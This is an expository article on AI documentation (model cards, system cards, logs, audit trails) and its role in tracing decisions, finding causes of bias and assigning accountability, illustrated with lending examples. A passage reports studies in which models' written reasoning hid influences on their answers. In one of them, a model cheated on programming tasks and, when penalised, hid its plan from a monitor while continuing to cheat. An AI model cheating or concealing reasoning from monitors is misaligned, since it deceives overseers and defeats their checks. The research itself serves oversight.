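# Documentation of AI systems as a means of tracing decisions, finding the causes of errors and bias, and assigning accountability

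## What is transparency documentation, and what is it for?

Transparency documentation consists of written and machine-made records of how people built, tested, approved, changed and used an artificial intelligence (AI) system, kept so that others can examine them. It includes short public summaries of a model, confidential files for regulators, automatic logs from a running system, and the forms on which a manager approved a release. When something has gone wrong, or seems to have gone wrong, people use these records to establish what happened, why, and who must answer for it. Examples include a bank's software refusing a loan, a chatbot giving dangerous advice, or a program that guesses gender from photographs making far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

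### How an AI system comes about

Most current AI systems rest on machine learning. The developer collects a large set of examples, such as past loan applications with their outcomes, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs fit the examples, rather than writing the program's rules by hand. The model picks up patterns from the data, including unwanted ones. With conventional software, an investigator can read the source code and find the rule behind a result. *A comprehensive review of techniques for documenting artificial intelligence* (Königstorfer, 2024) points out that source code is less helpful for machine learning, because the system's behaviour depends on the training data and how people prepared it. Unless someone recorded those choices at the time, an investigator may have no way to recover them.

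An AI model is seldom used on its own. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) describes a service that translates speech from one language into speech in another. One model recognises the words, another translates them, and a third produces the new voice, but the customer sees none of these steps. Safe components can form an unsafe system, so documenting each component separately is not enough to document the whole system.

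The organisation that uses a system (the deployer) often did not build it, and the organisation that sells it (the provider) may have started from someone else's model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compares this arrangement to a supply chain. One company trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further on narrower data), a third hosts it, and a hospital or bank uses it with patients or customers. No single organisation controls the whole process, and usually none has all the records.

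### Four kinds of record

Records differ most usefully by what they describe.

| Kind of record | What it describes | Who writes it, and when | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published summaries (datasheets, model cards, FactSheets, system cards) | A dataset, a model, a service or a whole system, as it stood on a given date | The dataset's creators or the provider, usually for a release | Customers, other developers, researchers, the public |
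| Technical file | Design, data, tests and changes, in detail | The provider, during development and after later changes | Regulators, auditors, the provider's own staff |
| Logs and decision records | Events in the running system; the particulars of one decision | Software, automatically, during use; for some decision records, the official who decides | The deployer's staff, investigators, the person affected |
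| Governance records (approvals, waivers, attestations) | What people authorised, and on what conditions | The responsible person, at the time of the decision | Internal reviewers, auditors, regulators |

Providers usually keep the technical file to themselves. *AI System Documentation* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, collects views from companies and civil society on what such a file should contain: design choices, the composition of the training data, the data the system uses in operation, and test results for each version. One auditing firm proposed that the file should contain at least everything another team would need to retrain the model, down to the seed of the random number generator. Deployers should also record what they put into service, what they changed between development and deployment, and what problems they met.

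Much of the information in transparency documentation is commercially sensitive, and some would help an attacker. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) therefore separates information for the general public from information for trusted recipients such as government. The European Union's AI Act legally requires a technical file for high-risk systems.

A log is an automatic, time-stamped record of events that occur while the system runs. A decision record collects the information relevant to one outcome. For a refused loan, the log might hold the time, the model version and the score. The decision record would add the income the applicant gave, the cut-off the bank applied, and the name of the officer who confirmed the refusal.

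Governance records document people's decisions about the system. Ojewale and colleagues distinguish approvals (of a dataset or a wider release, for example), waivers (permission to depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose) and attestations (someone's assurance that the licences are in order or the testing is complete). Each entry should include an owner, a reason and a scope. Many organisations keep this information in email threads and tickets, and not in the tools engineers use to track technical changes. An audit trail combines both kinds of information in one chronological record, so a reader can see when a given version went live and who allowed it.

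### Where the published forms came from

In March 2018, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a published summary for datasets, modelled on the datasheets used in electronics. Every electronic component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Datasets had no equivalent, although a flaw in the data can spread through an AI system much as a faulty capacitor affects a circuit. The paper set out questions under seven headings, from the motivation for a dataset to its maintenance. They include who paid for the dataset, which groups of people appear in it, whether those people consented, and which uses to avoid.

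"Datasheets for Datasets" aimed to give people choosing a dataset the information they needed, and to make people creating one think about what they were doing while they could still change course. To encourage that reflection, Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the process and worded the questions to discourage yes/no answers. They also tested the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when they were grouped under one heading, so the final version spreads them across the stages of the work. On lawyers' advice, its questions are about facts relevant to regulatory compliance, not directly about whether a dataset complies.

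A datasheet is the creators' own account of their dataset, and an investigator has to treat it as one. It was not meant to track versions or provenance (where data came from and what people did to it), or to prove what the dataset contains.

IBM followed with FactSheets in August 2018. They were based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document used in telecommunications and transport, in which a manufacturer tests its own product and declares that it meets a standard. Arnold and colleagues wanted a declaration for the finished AI service, because a customer's programmers work with the service rather than the models or datasets inside it. The provider would fill it in, voluntarily at first. The researchers recognised that a supplier free to choose how its service is measured may choose flattering measures, so they proposed standardising the tests.

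In October of the same year, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them Google researchers, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They had observed that systematic errors in commercial products came to light only after release, when the people affected reported them. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. A model card would state in one or two pages what a model is for, what it is not for, and how well it performs, with results broken down by group and by combinations of groups.

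The case for reporting error rates for combinations of groups, such as Black women, came from a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The company had hired many white women as secretaries and many Black men for factory work. The judges reasoned that because it hired both women and Black people, it could not have discriminated against Black women. Separate error rates for women and for Black people can similarly hide a model's higher error rate for Black women. Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for readers ranging from software developers to policymakers, as well as people affected by a model, who might use its card to seek a remedy.

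Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues introduced system cards in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022) as overviews of all the components of a system and how they interact. The first card covered how Instagram ranks posts. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), Meta explains why it documents more than the model. The company may use the same image classifier to flag harmful content in one system and recommend posts in another, and a card for the classifier alone would leave out that difference. Meta also acknowledges that a system card goes out of date as the system changes, and that too much detail could help people attack the system.

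These forms spread quickly. By January 2020, Microsoft, Google and IBM were piloting datasheets inside product teams. Google Research's *Introducing the Model Card Toolkit for Easier Model Transparency Reporting* offered developers a standard template, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 model cards. Meta published 22 system cards for Facebook and Instagram. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 survey, recommends that organisations admit no training dataset to their registries without a datasheet. NTIA found that developers who publish such documents often cite the model card paper as their template, though the contents vary considerably.

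The labels have come to cover a wider range of documents. One of the two original examples of a model card described a program that detects smiles. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and a list of corrections was added two days after its date of issue. The card for version 5.2 of the two models appeared in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews it under headings that include biological threats, cybersecurity and an outside evaluator's report on the model's capabilities. A modern system card can be as long as a technical file, but the provider still chooses what to make public in it.

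### What accountability means

Many of these proposals promise accountability, a word that people often use as general praise for a well-run organisation. A narrower definition is more useful for deciding what to record. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on European government, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

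The actor can be a person or an organisation. For an AI system, it can be the provider, the deployer, or an official within either. The forum is whoever has a claim to the account, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The actor's obligation may come from law or from informal pressure, but the actor must feel bound by it, so a company that feels free to choose what to publish and when does not meet the definition.

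*Explaining* means giving the forum information about procedures and outcomes and, after a failure, reasons. Records can supply most of the information. Reasons are harder to reconstruct, and an approval that records what its author thought at the time is worth more than a justification written after a complaint.

*Questioning* requires the forum to be able to challenge the actor on whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. A published card covers the points its author chose, but a court or regulator that can demand the technical file and the logs can also examine points the card leaves out.

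*Judging* means that the forum approves or condemns the conduct. A record of intentions matters as much here as a record of events, because a reviewer who knows a system's approved purpose can tell whether the deployer departed from it.

*Consequences* can be fines, damages, disciplinary measures, a resignation or ruinous publicity. Scholars disagree about whether accountability needs them. Bovens holds that it does, because the possibility of a sanction, even if nobody imposes one, distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. The forum need not impose the sanction itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only expose a fault may prompt a parliament to act.

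On this definition, openness alone does not amount to accountability, because a provider could publish every record it has without facing scrutiny from any particular forum. In *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, who include several inventors of the published forms, likewise call documentation necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

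### Three jobs for one set of records

Investigators want documentation to do three jobs, and a record that serves for one may be useless for another. Tracing a decision means following an outcome back to the data, versions, settings and human choices that produced it. Finding a cause means identifying a factor whose correction would stop the failure from recurring, which usually takes test results and comparisons as well as a sequence of events. Naming who answers means connecting the failure to a person or organisation with authority over the matter. (Explaining in understandable terms why a model gave a particular output is a separate task, though the ethical principle of explicability couples it with answerability.)

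Ojewale and colleagues describe an invented case that shows how the jobs of documentation differ. A bank gives its customers an assistant for mortgage questions. The bank fine-tuned an outside provider's model on old customer service transcripts, with the approval of a risk committee. A customer follows the assistant's advice and later learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage does not suit the customer's income and risk profile.

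Suppose the bank kept good technical logs but no other records. Its reviewers could trace the advice to a particular version of the assistant, with particular instructions and settings, but could not tell who approved that configuration. Governance records would show who approved it and on what conditions, but not why the assistant recommended that mortgage. The old transcripts may have contained poor advice, the product catalogue may have supplied an outdated rule, or the provider's original model may have been at fault. Each possibility would point to a different person or company, so knowing who approved the configuration does not settle who should be held accountable. An audit trail offers chronology and "not causal explanation", as Ojewale and colleagues put it, so the bank would still have to analyse its logs and interview its staff to find the cause.

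## How does documenting an AI system differ from explaining its decisions?

The bank in the mortgage example could learn who approved its assistant without learning why the assistant gave bad advice. Writers on AI ethics often group both kinds of knowledge under one principle, explicability.

### Two questions under one principle

*A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (Floridi and Cowls, 2019) compared six sets of ethical principles for AI from 2017 and 2018, which contained 47 principles. Many of these matched the four principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, and act justly. The paper added a fifth principle, explicability, which combines intelligibility ("how does it work?") with accountability ("who is responsible for the way it works?").

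Floridi and Cowls argue that the other four principles depend on explicability. People cannot judge whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it does. They cannot sensibly decide what to delegate to it unless they know how it would act in their place. Justice requires knowing whom to hold accountable after a serious failure, and people cannot know that without understanding why the failure happened.

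Explaining how an AI system behaves and determining who is accountable for it often require different evidence. If a hospital started using a diagnostic system without the approval its own rules required, an inspector can find that out from the hospital's files without understanding the model. Engineers may also understand a fault completely without knowing who accepted the risk.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the European Commission, included the same principle in its non-binding *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). In the passage on *Explicability*, the group accepts that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output, or which combination of inputs contributed to it. For these "black box" systems it suggests other measures, such as traceability, auditability and open communication about what the system can do, provided that the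 system as a whole respects fundamental rights.

The guidelines divide transparency, one of their practical requirements, into three separate parts. Traceability means documenting the data, the labelling, the algorithms and the system's decisions, so that people can later find out why a decision was wrong. Explainability means that people can understand how the system reached its decisions. Communication includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020), a checklist for organisations, keeps these three headings and places auditability under accountability. An organisation could therefore do well on traceability and badly on explainability. Neither document specifies how good the records must be to make up for a missing explanation.

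### A claim and the evidence for it

An explanation of an output is a claim about why the system produced it. According to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), it should let an observer determine how far a particular input influenced the result. A general description of how the system works is not enough. For example, in 2015 Google's photo software labelled two Black people as gorillas. Saying that features of the picture resembled training images with that label would not explain the error, because the same is true of every label the software assigns, right or wrong.

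Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, work through an example with a credit-scoring model. The model estimates the probability that an applicant will fail to repay, and the bank refuses anyone whose score exceeds a threshold. One applicant has an income of 900, a stable job and two recent defaults. A common method called SHAP splits the score into a base value, which is the model's average output across the dataset, and a contribution from each feature:

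0.4 (base value) + 0.2 (income) + 0.3 (recent defaults) − 0.1 (stable job) = 0.8

The bank refuses the loan, and the recent defaults raised the score the most. Another method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, collects the model's score for each, and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes how the model behaves for applicants close to this one, which may differ from how it behaves in general. People apply both methods after training, to models too complex to read directly. Neither method is necessary for a short decision tree or a simple weighted sum, because anyone can follow the model's own rule.

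The SHAP figures add up to 0.8 by construction, so their sum is not proof that they describe the model well. They also depend on choices, such as which dataset the base value comes from.

Documentation of the same refusal might instead record which version of the model ran, on which inputs and when, that it returned a score of 0.8, and that the credit committee had set the threshold at 0.6 in January. These statements can also be false, but an investigator checks them differently, by comparing them with other records and interviewing the committee. They are evidence of what people built, did and decided, but they don't explain why the model produced that score.

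A report for the European Parliament, which Tajouri and colleagues summarise, makes a similar distinction. It uses "transparency" for access to a system's code, documentation and training data, and "explainability" for meaningful information beyond those materials. Someone with access to all of these materials may still understand very little about the system.

Documentation and explanations support each other. To test the claim that the defaults drove the refusal, an engineer can change the number of defaults from two to zero, run the model again and see whether the score falls as predicted. This is possible only if the bank has kept the exact model version, the original inputs and the settings. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that developers can make any computer system reproducible in this sense, even one that uses randomness, and calls it malpractice to leave out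 reproducibility where a system ought to have it. An explanation also helps an investigator decide which records to examine. If the defaults mattered most, the investigator should first check the record of where the bank got its information about them.

### One refusal, four ways

Suppose first that the bank has both an explanation and good records. The applicant learns that two defaults counted most against them and can object that one belongs to someone else with the same name. The bank can trace that entry to the company that supplied it. A regulator can ask the credit committee why it chose a threshold of 0.6. If the explanation was wrong, a rerun has a fair chance of revealing the error.

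Now suppose the bank gives the applicant the SHAP figures but has kept nothing else, and has since replaced the model. Nobody can rerun the case or find out who set the threshold, so the applicant has to take the figures on trust. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) points out that after-the-fact methods identify the influential features but offer "no explicit locus of responsibility". It proposes building structured, inspectable reasoning into a system before it produces any output. This would make the "how" easier to examine, but somebody would still have to record who chose the standards the reasoning follows.

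With records but no explanation, the bank can show what data it trained the model on, how accurate the model was for different groups, and who approved it, but not why this applicant scored 0.8. Whether that is enough depends on how far a good track record can justify accepting a decision. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) imagines a neuroradiologist defending a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. She highlights deposits in the brain scan and says that she trained on thousands of patients' scans and that her past classifications have been highly accurate. Peters considers these together strong reasons for accepting her conclusion. Only the highlighted deposits concern this patient, though. Documentation can supply the other two kinds of evidence, training and past accuracy, for an AI model.

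The philosopher Scott Robbins gives an example that supports the opposite view. The best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient, and a nurse asks why. Saying that the surgeon is the best in the world does not answer the question. A good record is a reason to rely on someone in general, and it makes any given decision less likely to be wrong, but it cannot show that a particular decision was right. The expert group's fallback for black boxes has the same limit. Traceability can show that a bank used a model responsibly without resolving a particular applicant's complaint.

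Where the bank has neither explanation nor records, outsiders can only study results in bulk. Kroll cites the news organisation ProPublica's review of COMPAS, a program that rates how likely arrested people are to be arrested again. Black arrestees were nearly twice as likely as white arrestees to receive a wrong high-risk rating. The review revealed a pattern that the program's users had not noticed, but it could not explain any individual's rating. ProPublica could make the comparison only because public authorities had kept records of the scores and later arrests.

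### Robbins's objection

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that explanations should be required for particular decisions, not for AI systems as such. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he does not mind if she suddenly starts dancing and cannot say why. The need for an explanation comes from the act and the harm it can do, and Robbins thinks this should hold whether a person or an AI makes the decision.

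A principle requiring all AI to explain its decisions would also rule out useful systems. Robbins describes software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It recognised them with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and on average 30 seconds sooner. He argues that if it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it, so people should judge it on its accuracy and not on its reasons. In a footnote, he concedes that operators may come to assume there is no cardiac arrest unless the software reports one, and then miss cases they would have caught on their own. The software could then cause deaths that would not show up in its accuracy figures. To detect this, the emergency service would have to record what the software reported and what the operator did next.

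Robbins argues that an explanation of a high-stakes decision, such as a loan refusal, is useful only to someone who can tell acceptable considerations from unacceptable ones. But if lenders already know which considerations are acceptable, he argues, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. He concludes that nobody should use opaque machine learning for decisions that require an explanation.

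Defenders of the principle can answer that it usually comes with a qualification. An earlier paper by Floridi, Cowls and others asked for explanations only of "socially significant decisions". Robbins replies that a precise version of this qualification would be a list of decisions that need explaining and would no longer have anything to do with AI. That seems right as a point about wording, but it makes less practical difference than it appears to, because any such list would include decisions about loans, diagnoses and prison sentences.

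Recognising a bad reason for a decision is much easier than writing a complete rule for making it. A loan officer can see at once that an applicant's neighbourhood is no ground for refusal, yet be unable to say how to weigh income, savings and job history for every applicant. A lender might therefore use machine learning to find the weights and have a person reject improper grounds. It is harder to determine whether the system's explanations are accurate enough for that person to do so.

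*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* defends requiring AI to be explainable by starting from the needs of the decision-maker, whereas Robbins and others had concentrated on the decision or on the people it affects. A doctor who knows only that a system is usually right cannot tell which of its results to overrule.

Other critics doubt that current methods can achieve what the principle is meant to achieve. Babic and Cohen, in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, argue that explainability should meet certain conditions before it becomes a moral or legal requirement, and that the prevailing methods often fail to meet them, for instance because they cannot guide people's actions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* draws on the philosophy of explanation to reach a similar conclusion, and recommends judging automated decisions by their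 outcomes. That recommendation makes records more important, because outcomes must be recorded before anyone can evaluate them.

Robbins's objection concerns how a system works and has little bearing on who is responsible for it. He says that a developer can be open about training data without being able to explain any particular output, and that information about data, bias tests and designers' intentions may help society decide whether to use a system at all. One of his examples is software that classifies moles as cancerous or harmless. It outperforms dermatologists overall but does badly on dark skin. Robbins points out that skin colour is not among the software's reasons for its classifications, so explaining a single result would not reveal the problem, but a record of test results by skin tone would.

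### Records of human choices

Kroll goes further than Robbins and denies that any computer system is wholly inscrutable. He argues that people who call systems inscrutable are looking at the mechanism when they should look at the people who chose it. Those people decided that the system was fit for a purpose and had grounds for believing it, and others can examine those grounds even when nobody understands the model's internal calculations.

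He therefore argues that critics should ask not only for code and data, but also how the developers settled on the requirements, who settled them, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them, and how they know that the finished system meets the requirements. His example is a credit model that learns to favour well-dressed borrowers. Good clothes may go with a good income, but they do not make anyone creditworthy, and a borrower could buy a suit to influence the model. A lender that tested its model critically would reject the model before it refused anyone a loan. If the lender did no such testing, that omission counts against it, however the model's individual outputs are later explained.

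Kroll also prefers this approach because explanations of single decisions miss effects that appear only across groups, such as higher error rates for a minority. Another of Kroll's reasons is that a plausible explanation of a wrong answer can do harm, because people tend to trust answers more when they come from a machine.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes a similar argument by comparing AI with bookkeeping. Auditors examine a company's accounts and procedures without knowing how its accountants' brains work, and courts hold people responsible without scanning their brains. For Bryson, accountability for software requires evidence of due care in building, testing, changing and running it, which developers can provide if they choose to keep it.

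The argument is persuasive on organisational responsibility, and it explains why a regulator may learn more from the minutes of an approval meeting than from a diagram of a neural network. But it depends on the records existing and being accessible. Kroll acknowledges that poorly documented development is remarkably common, and that the people who need information about a system's design generally cannot get it.

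He also claims too much when he writes that information about design decisions "always fulfils the key requirements of a meaningful explanation". An applicant who receives the bank's entire design file still does not know why she was refused and her neighbour was not. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, point out that people need to know a decision's rationale, as well as how the system works, to contest it. The expert group likewise warns that without such information nobody can properly contest a decision. For this reason, some laws give affected people a right to an explanation.

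Robbins holds that explanations should go mainly to the person using the system, such as the physician or the loan officer, because a loan applicant cannot judge whether a certain ratio of debt to income warrants a refusal. Even if that is true, the applicant can check whether the ratio is correct, because she knows her own debts. She is often the only person in the process who would notice that the bank has recorded someone else's debts as hers. The loan officer would not notice the error, even with an excellent explanation of how the system used the ratio.

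### Explaining is not justifying

Even a correct explanation of a decision does not show whether the decision was acceptable. In *Beyond Explainability* (2022), Henin and Le Métayer distinguish explanations, which are descriptive and depend only on the system, from justifications, which are normative and refer to a standard outside the system, such as a law or a lending policy. Tajouri and colleagues likewise distinguish describing how someone made a decision from giving reasons meant to make it acceptable to the people it affects. They apply this distinction to university admissions in France.

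An explanation of a decision may not justify it, and a decision made for a bad reason may still be correct. Robbins imagines a chess player who moves a piece because it makes the board look more balanced. That reason fully explains the move but does not justify it, even though the move may be the best one available for reasons the player never considered. Similarly, a program that flags a man as dangerous because of his race might be right about him, but its ground for flagging him would still be unacceptable. A judge who saw only the correct result would have no reason to distrust the program's next one.

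Justifying the loan refusal requires at least three things: the facts about the applicant must be true, a standard must make those facts grounds for refusal, and someone must have had the authority to adopt that standard. The SHAP figures establish none of these. They show how much two defaults weighed in the score, but not whether the defaults happened or whether a bank may treat two defaults as decisive. The lending policy, its date and the name of the body that approved it belong in the documentation.

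Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that procedural fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions depend more on justifiability, meaning an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct, than on openness about its inner workings. Their view fits what most refused applicants want to know, but the chess example shows a risk. If a justification need not match what produced the decision, a bank could refuse people on improper grounds and attach a respectable reason to each refusal afterwards. This risk is another reason to prefer grounds that officials recorded at the time.

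### When the model writes out its reasons

Many current language models write a passage of reasoning before they give an answer. A deployer can log this text word for word, with a timestamp. The log may be a perfect record of what the model wrote, but the reasoning can still be wrong about why the model gave that answer.

In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to the hinted answer, very probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases the text usually presented some other route to the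 answer, so someone reading only the logged reasoning would not have known about the hint.

The hints were artificial, but misleading reasoning also occurs without them. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and wrote a coherent argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini and far lower for the strongest models tested. All these models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The method remains useful because comparing answers across several runs reveals unfaithful reasoning that even a careful record of a single run would not.

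*When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) argues that a model's internal patterns do not correspond to human concepts, so any explanation in words is a translation that nobody can check against the original. This is a reason for caution about after-the-fact methods such as SHAP and LIME, and also about written reasoning. The paper cites an experiment in which people with advanced training in mathematics and machine learning found SHAP explanations confusing and classified cases no better with them than without them. Robbins overstates the difficulty of checking, since the hint experiments show that researchers can catch a false account by changing the input and observing the answer, though only for influences they think to test.

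Written reasoning is still worth keeping. In another 2025 study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to detect cheating on programming tasks. The second model caught far more cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions, because the first model often wrote down its plan to cheat. When the researchers penalised it for this during training, it learned to leave out the plan but kept cheating. An investigator can therefore give more weight to an improper reason that appears in the text than to the absence of one, and should find out whether the developer trained the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

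The log is firmer evidence about the people who read it than about the model. If a loan officer confirmed a refusal after reading the model's reasoning, that text contributed to the officer's decision, even if it misdescribes how the model reached its score. The exact wording helps establish whether the officer had good grounds for agreeing or missed a gap in the argument that a careful reader would have noticed.

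## What must be recorded so that a single decision can be traced?

In this invented example, a mortgage lender licenses an underwriting system from a vendor. The system gathers the applicant's documents and a credit report, and sends them to a large language model that a third company trained and runs on its own servers. The model returns a risk score from 0 to 100. The lender refuses applications that score 65 or more, unless an underwriter finds grounds for an exception. On 2 March 2026 an applicant scores 71, an underwriter confirms the refusal, and the lender writes to her. She replies that the car loan in her credit report is not hers.

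Two short formulas list what went into the refusal:

y = f(x; m, c, r, s)

d = g(y, h)

The output y is the score of 71 with a recommendation to refuse. It depends on:

- x, the application;
- m, the model version;
- c, the configuration, which includes the prompt (the written instructions to the model), the cut-off and any filters;
- r, the data and tool results that the system fetched while it ran, such as the credit report;
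- s, the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices a language model makes as it picks each word.

The decision d, the refusal, depends on y and on h, which is what the underwriter did with it.

In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose judging records by whether a reviewer can reconstruct a single decision from them alone. They surveyed research on AI agents that trade shares and looked for five elements: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link from each order to its purpose, the model version and configuration, and any human intervention. The most that any study recorded was three of the five.

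### What is lost with each missing term

If the lender did not keep the input x, nobody can check that the model scored the application the applicant sent. Software often summarises documents before the model receives them, and Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, points out that if one step drops a detail, such as a source of income, later steps cannot recover it. The lender therefore needs to keep both the documents as submitted and the text as the model received it, with the source and arrival time of each item. Ren and colleagues give the invented example of a trading agent that buys shares because of a headline someone has altered. The agent's records look normal, so a reviewer can find the fault only by checking the headline against the original news feed.

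The model version (m) matters most for applicants near a cut-off. Han trained a simple credit model on real applications, then retrained it on more data with the same code and cut-offs. Overall accuracy barely changed, but 23 of 1,937 test applications got a different outcome. In one, the estimated risk fell from 0.5580 to 0.5488, below the cut-off of 0.55, so a denial became a referral to a person. An auditor who had only the newer model could not reproduce that denial. Han reproduced it with the older version, then tested the reasons given for it by changing three factors one at a time. Each change turned the denial into a referral, as expected from the stated reasons.

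The record must include the model version, because a product name does not identify it. Han ran 32 invented financial cases through four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The first two releases agreed on every case, but from the third release on, about one verdict in ten differed from the original. Different cases changed in the third and fourth releases, so a lender could not have guessed which old decisions to re-examine.

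The configuration (c) separates the model's part in the refusal from the lender's and the vendor's. A score of 71 leads to refusal only because somebody set the cut-off at 65. The configuration also includes the arrangement of the steps, which can change the verdict. Han gave the same small model the same 32 cases, first in a single call and then through a chain of ten agents that passed reports to one another. Each arrangement gave the same verdicts every time it was repeated, but the two agreed on only 16 cases. For filters, *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) records the task, the rule, the evidence and the outcome of every run, including those that block nothing, because letting something through is also a decision.

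Configuration records can contain errors that are easy to miss. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed 2,957 recorded runs of AI agents on invented compliance and data-repair tasks. For Anthropic's models, the logs listed a temperature of zero (the setting that minimises randomness), but the requests did not specify a temperature. A log should therefore record both the settings the operators intended and those the software sent. When the test software could not find a valid decision in a model's answer, it filled in the last option on its list without marking these cases in the logs. In a lending system, this kind of default could turn an unreadable answer into a refusal.

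The applicant's complaint about the car loan depends on whose credit report the system requested. Many logs list only the names of the tools a system used, so they would show that it requested a credit report, but not whose. Khatchadourian recommends also keeping the search terms and the results, because the same decision can rest on different evidence. In the data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the same decision in all three trials in 84% of cases, but made the same sequence of tool calls in only 26%. In one case, all three runs quarantined a record with a negative share price, but only one called the tool for alerting a person.

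The seed (s) helps show whether an applicant was rejected by chance. Han ran a small model locally and found that it always repeated its verdict at temperature zero. With no temperature or seed supplied, it gave its usual verdict only 83% of the time. Users of hosted models often cannot record the seed. According to Han, Anthropic has never exposed seeds to its customers. A lender without access to the seed can record that it was unavailable and run borderline applications several times to see how much the score varies.

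Finally, h shows whether a person decided anything. The entry "Confirmed by underwriter" doesn't distinguish an underwriter who studied one file for twenty minutes from one who cleared forty files in the same time. A useful entry lists what the screen showed, which documents the underwriter opened and when, whether she could overrule the system, and what she wrote. Human interventions were among the rarest items in the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed, while the agents' own reasoning was among the most common.

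### Why a replay can fail

With every term on file, an investigator could try to replay the refusal by running the same application through the same system and comparing the results. Kroll's argument that developers can make any computer system reproducible applies to companies that control their own software, but the lender controls neither the model nor the machines it runs on.

Providers retire old releases, so the version used for a decision may no longer be available. They also remove controls needed to replay the decision. Han reports that Claude Opus 5 rejects any request that sets the temperature to zero, because Anthropic has withdrawn the setting.

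Hardware can also change the result. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. If a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it gets 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work at Thinking Machines Lab, attributes much of the variation in hosted models to this kind of effect. A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in a batch can change the order of the additions. The applicant's score might therefore depend slightly on how busy the server was, even with a fixed seed.

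*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that different processors, drivers and software libraries have similar effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two types of graphics processor under the same settings and found that a model's word probabilities varied slightly more on one than on the other. Such differences are usually too small to notice, but a language model chooses each word based on the previous ones, so a single changed word can lead to a different answer. In 960 runs of Claude Opus 5, Han saw one verdict change from a clear credit approval to a referral, with a plausible reason based on a single missed payment. Han acknowledges that one case is not enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that the change can happen. Providers can prevent the batching effect with special software, at least on fixed hardware, but the lender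 cannot install it for them.

Live data also complicate replay. If the credit bureau has corrected the car loan since March, a replay that fetches the report again will test a different case. Khatchadourian therefore distinguishes a live rerun from a controlled replay, which feeds the system the responses saved from the original run. Even saved responses may not be enough, because the replay may request data that the original run did not.

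*The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes software that avoids most of these problems by replaying stored responses instead of calling the model again. It stores every model and tool response under a fingerprint of the exact request. A replay would confirm that the vendor's software turns a score of 71 into a recommendation to refuse, but it could not show why the model returned 71 or whether the model would return it again.

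Han proposes keeping a runnable copy of the model, together with its settings, tool results and cut-offs. Where the provider will not allow that, the lender can run a model on its own machines or give the system less authority. Mortgage lenders already depend heavily on outside systems. In 24.4 million US applications from 2019 to 2023, two systems handled between 78% and 90% of automated assessments every year. These figures do not show whether lenders can replay old decisions.

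A replay can succeed even when the system works poorly. In one of Han's tests, a small model at temperature zero repeated every output exactly on 32 real credit applications, but it had approved all 32, including 12 that an earlier model had denied.

### The process around the decision

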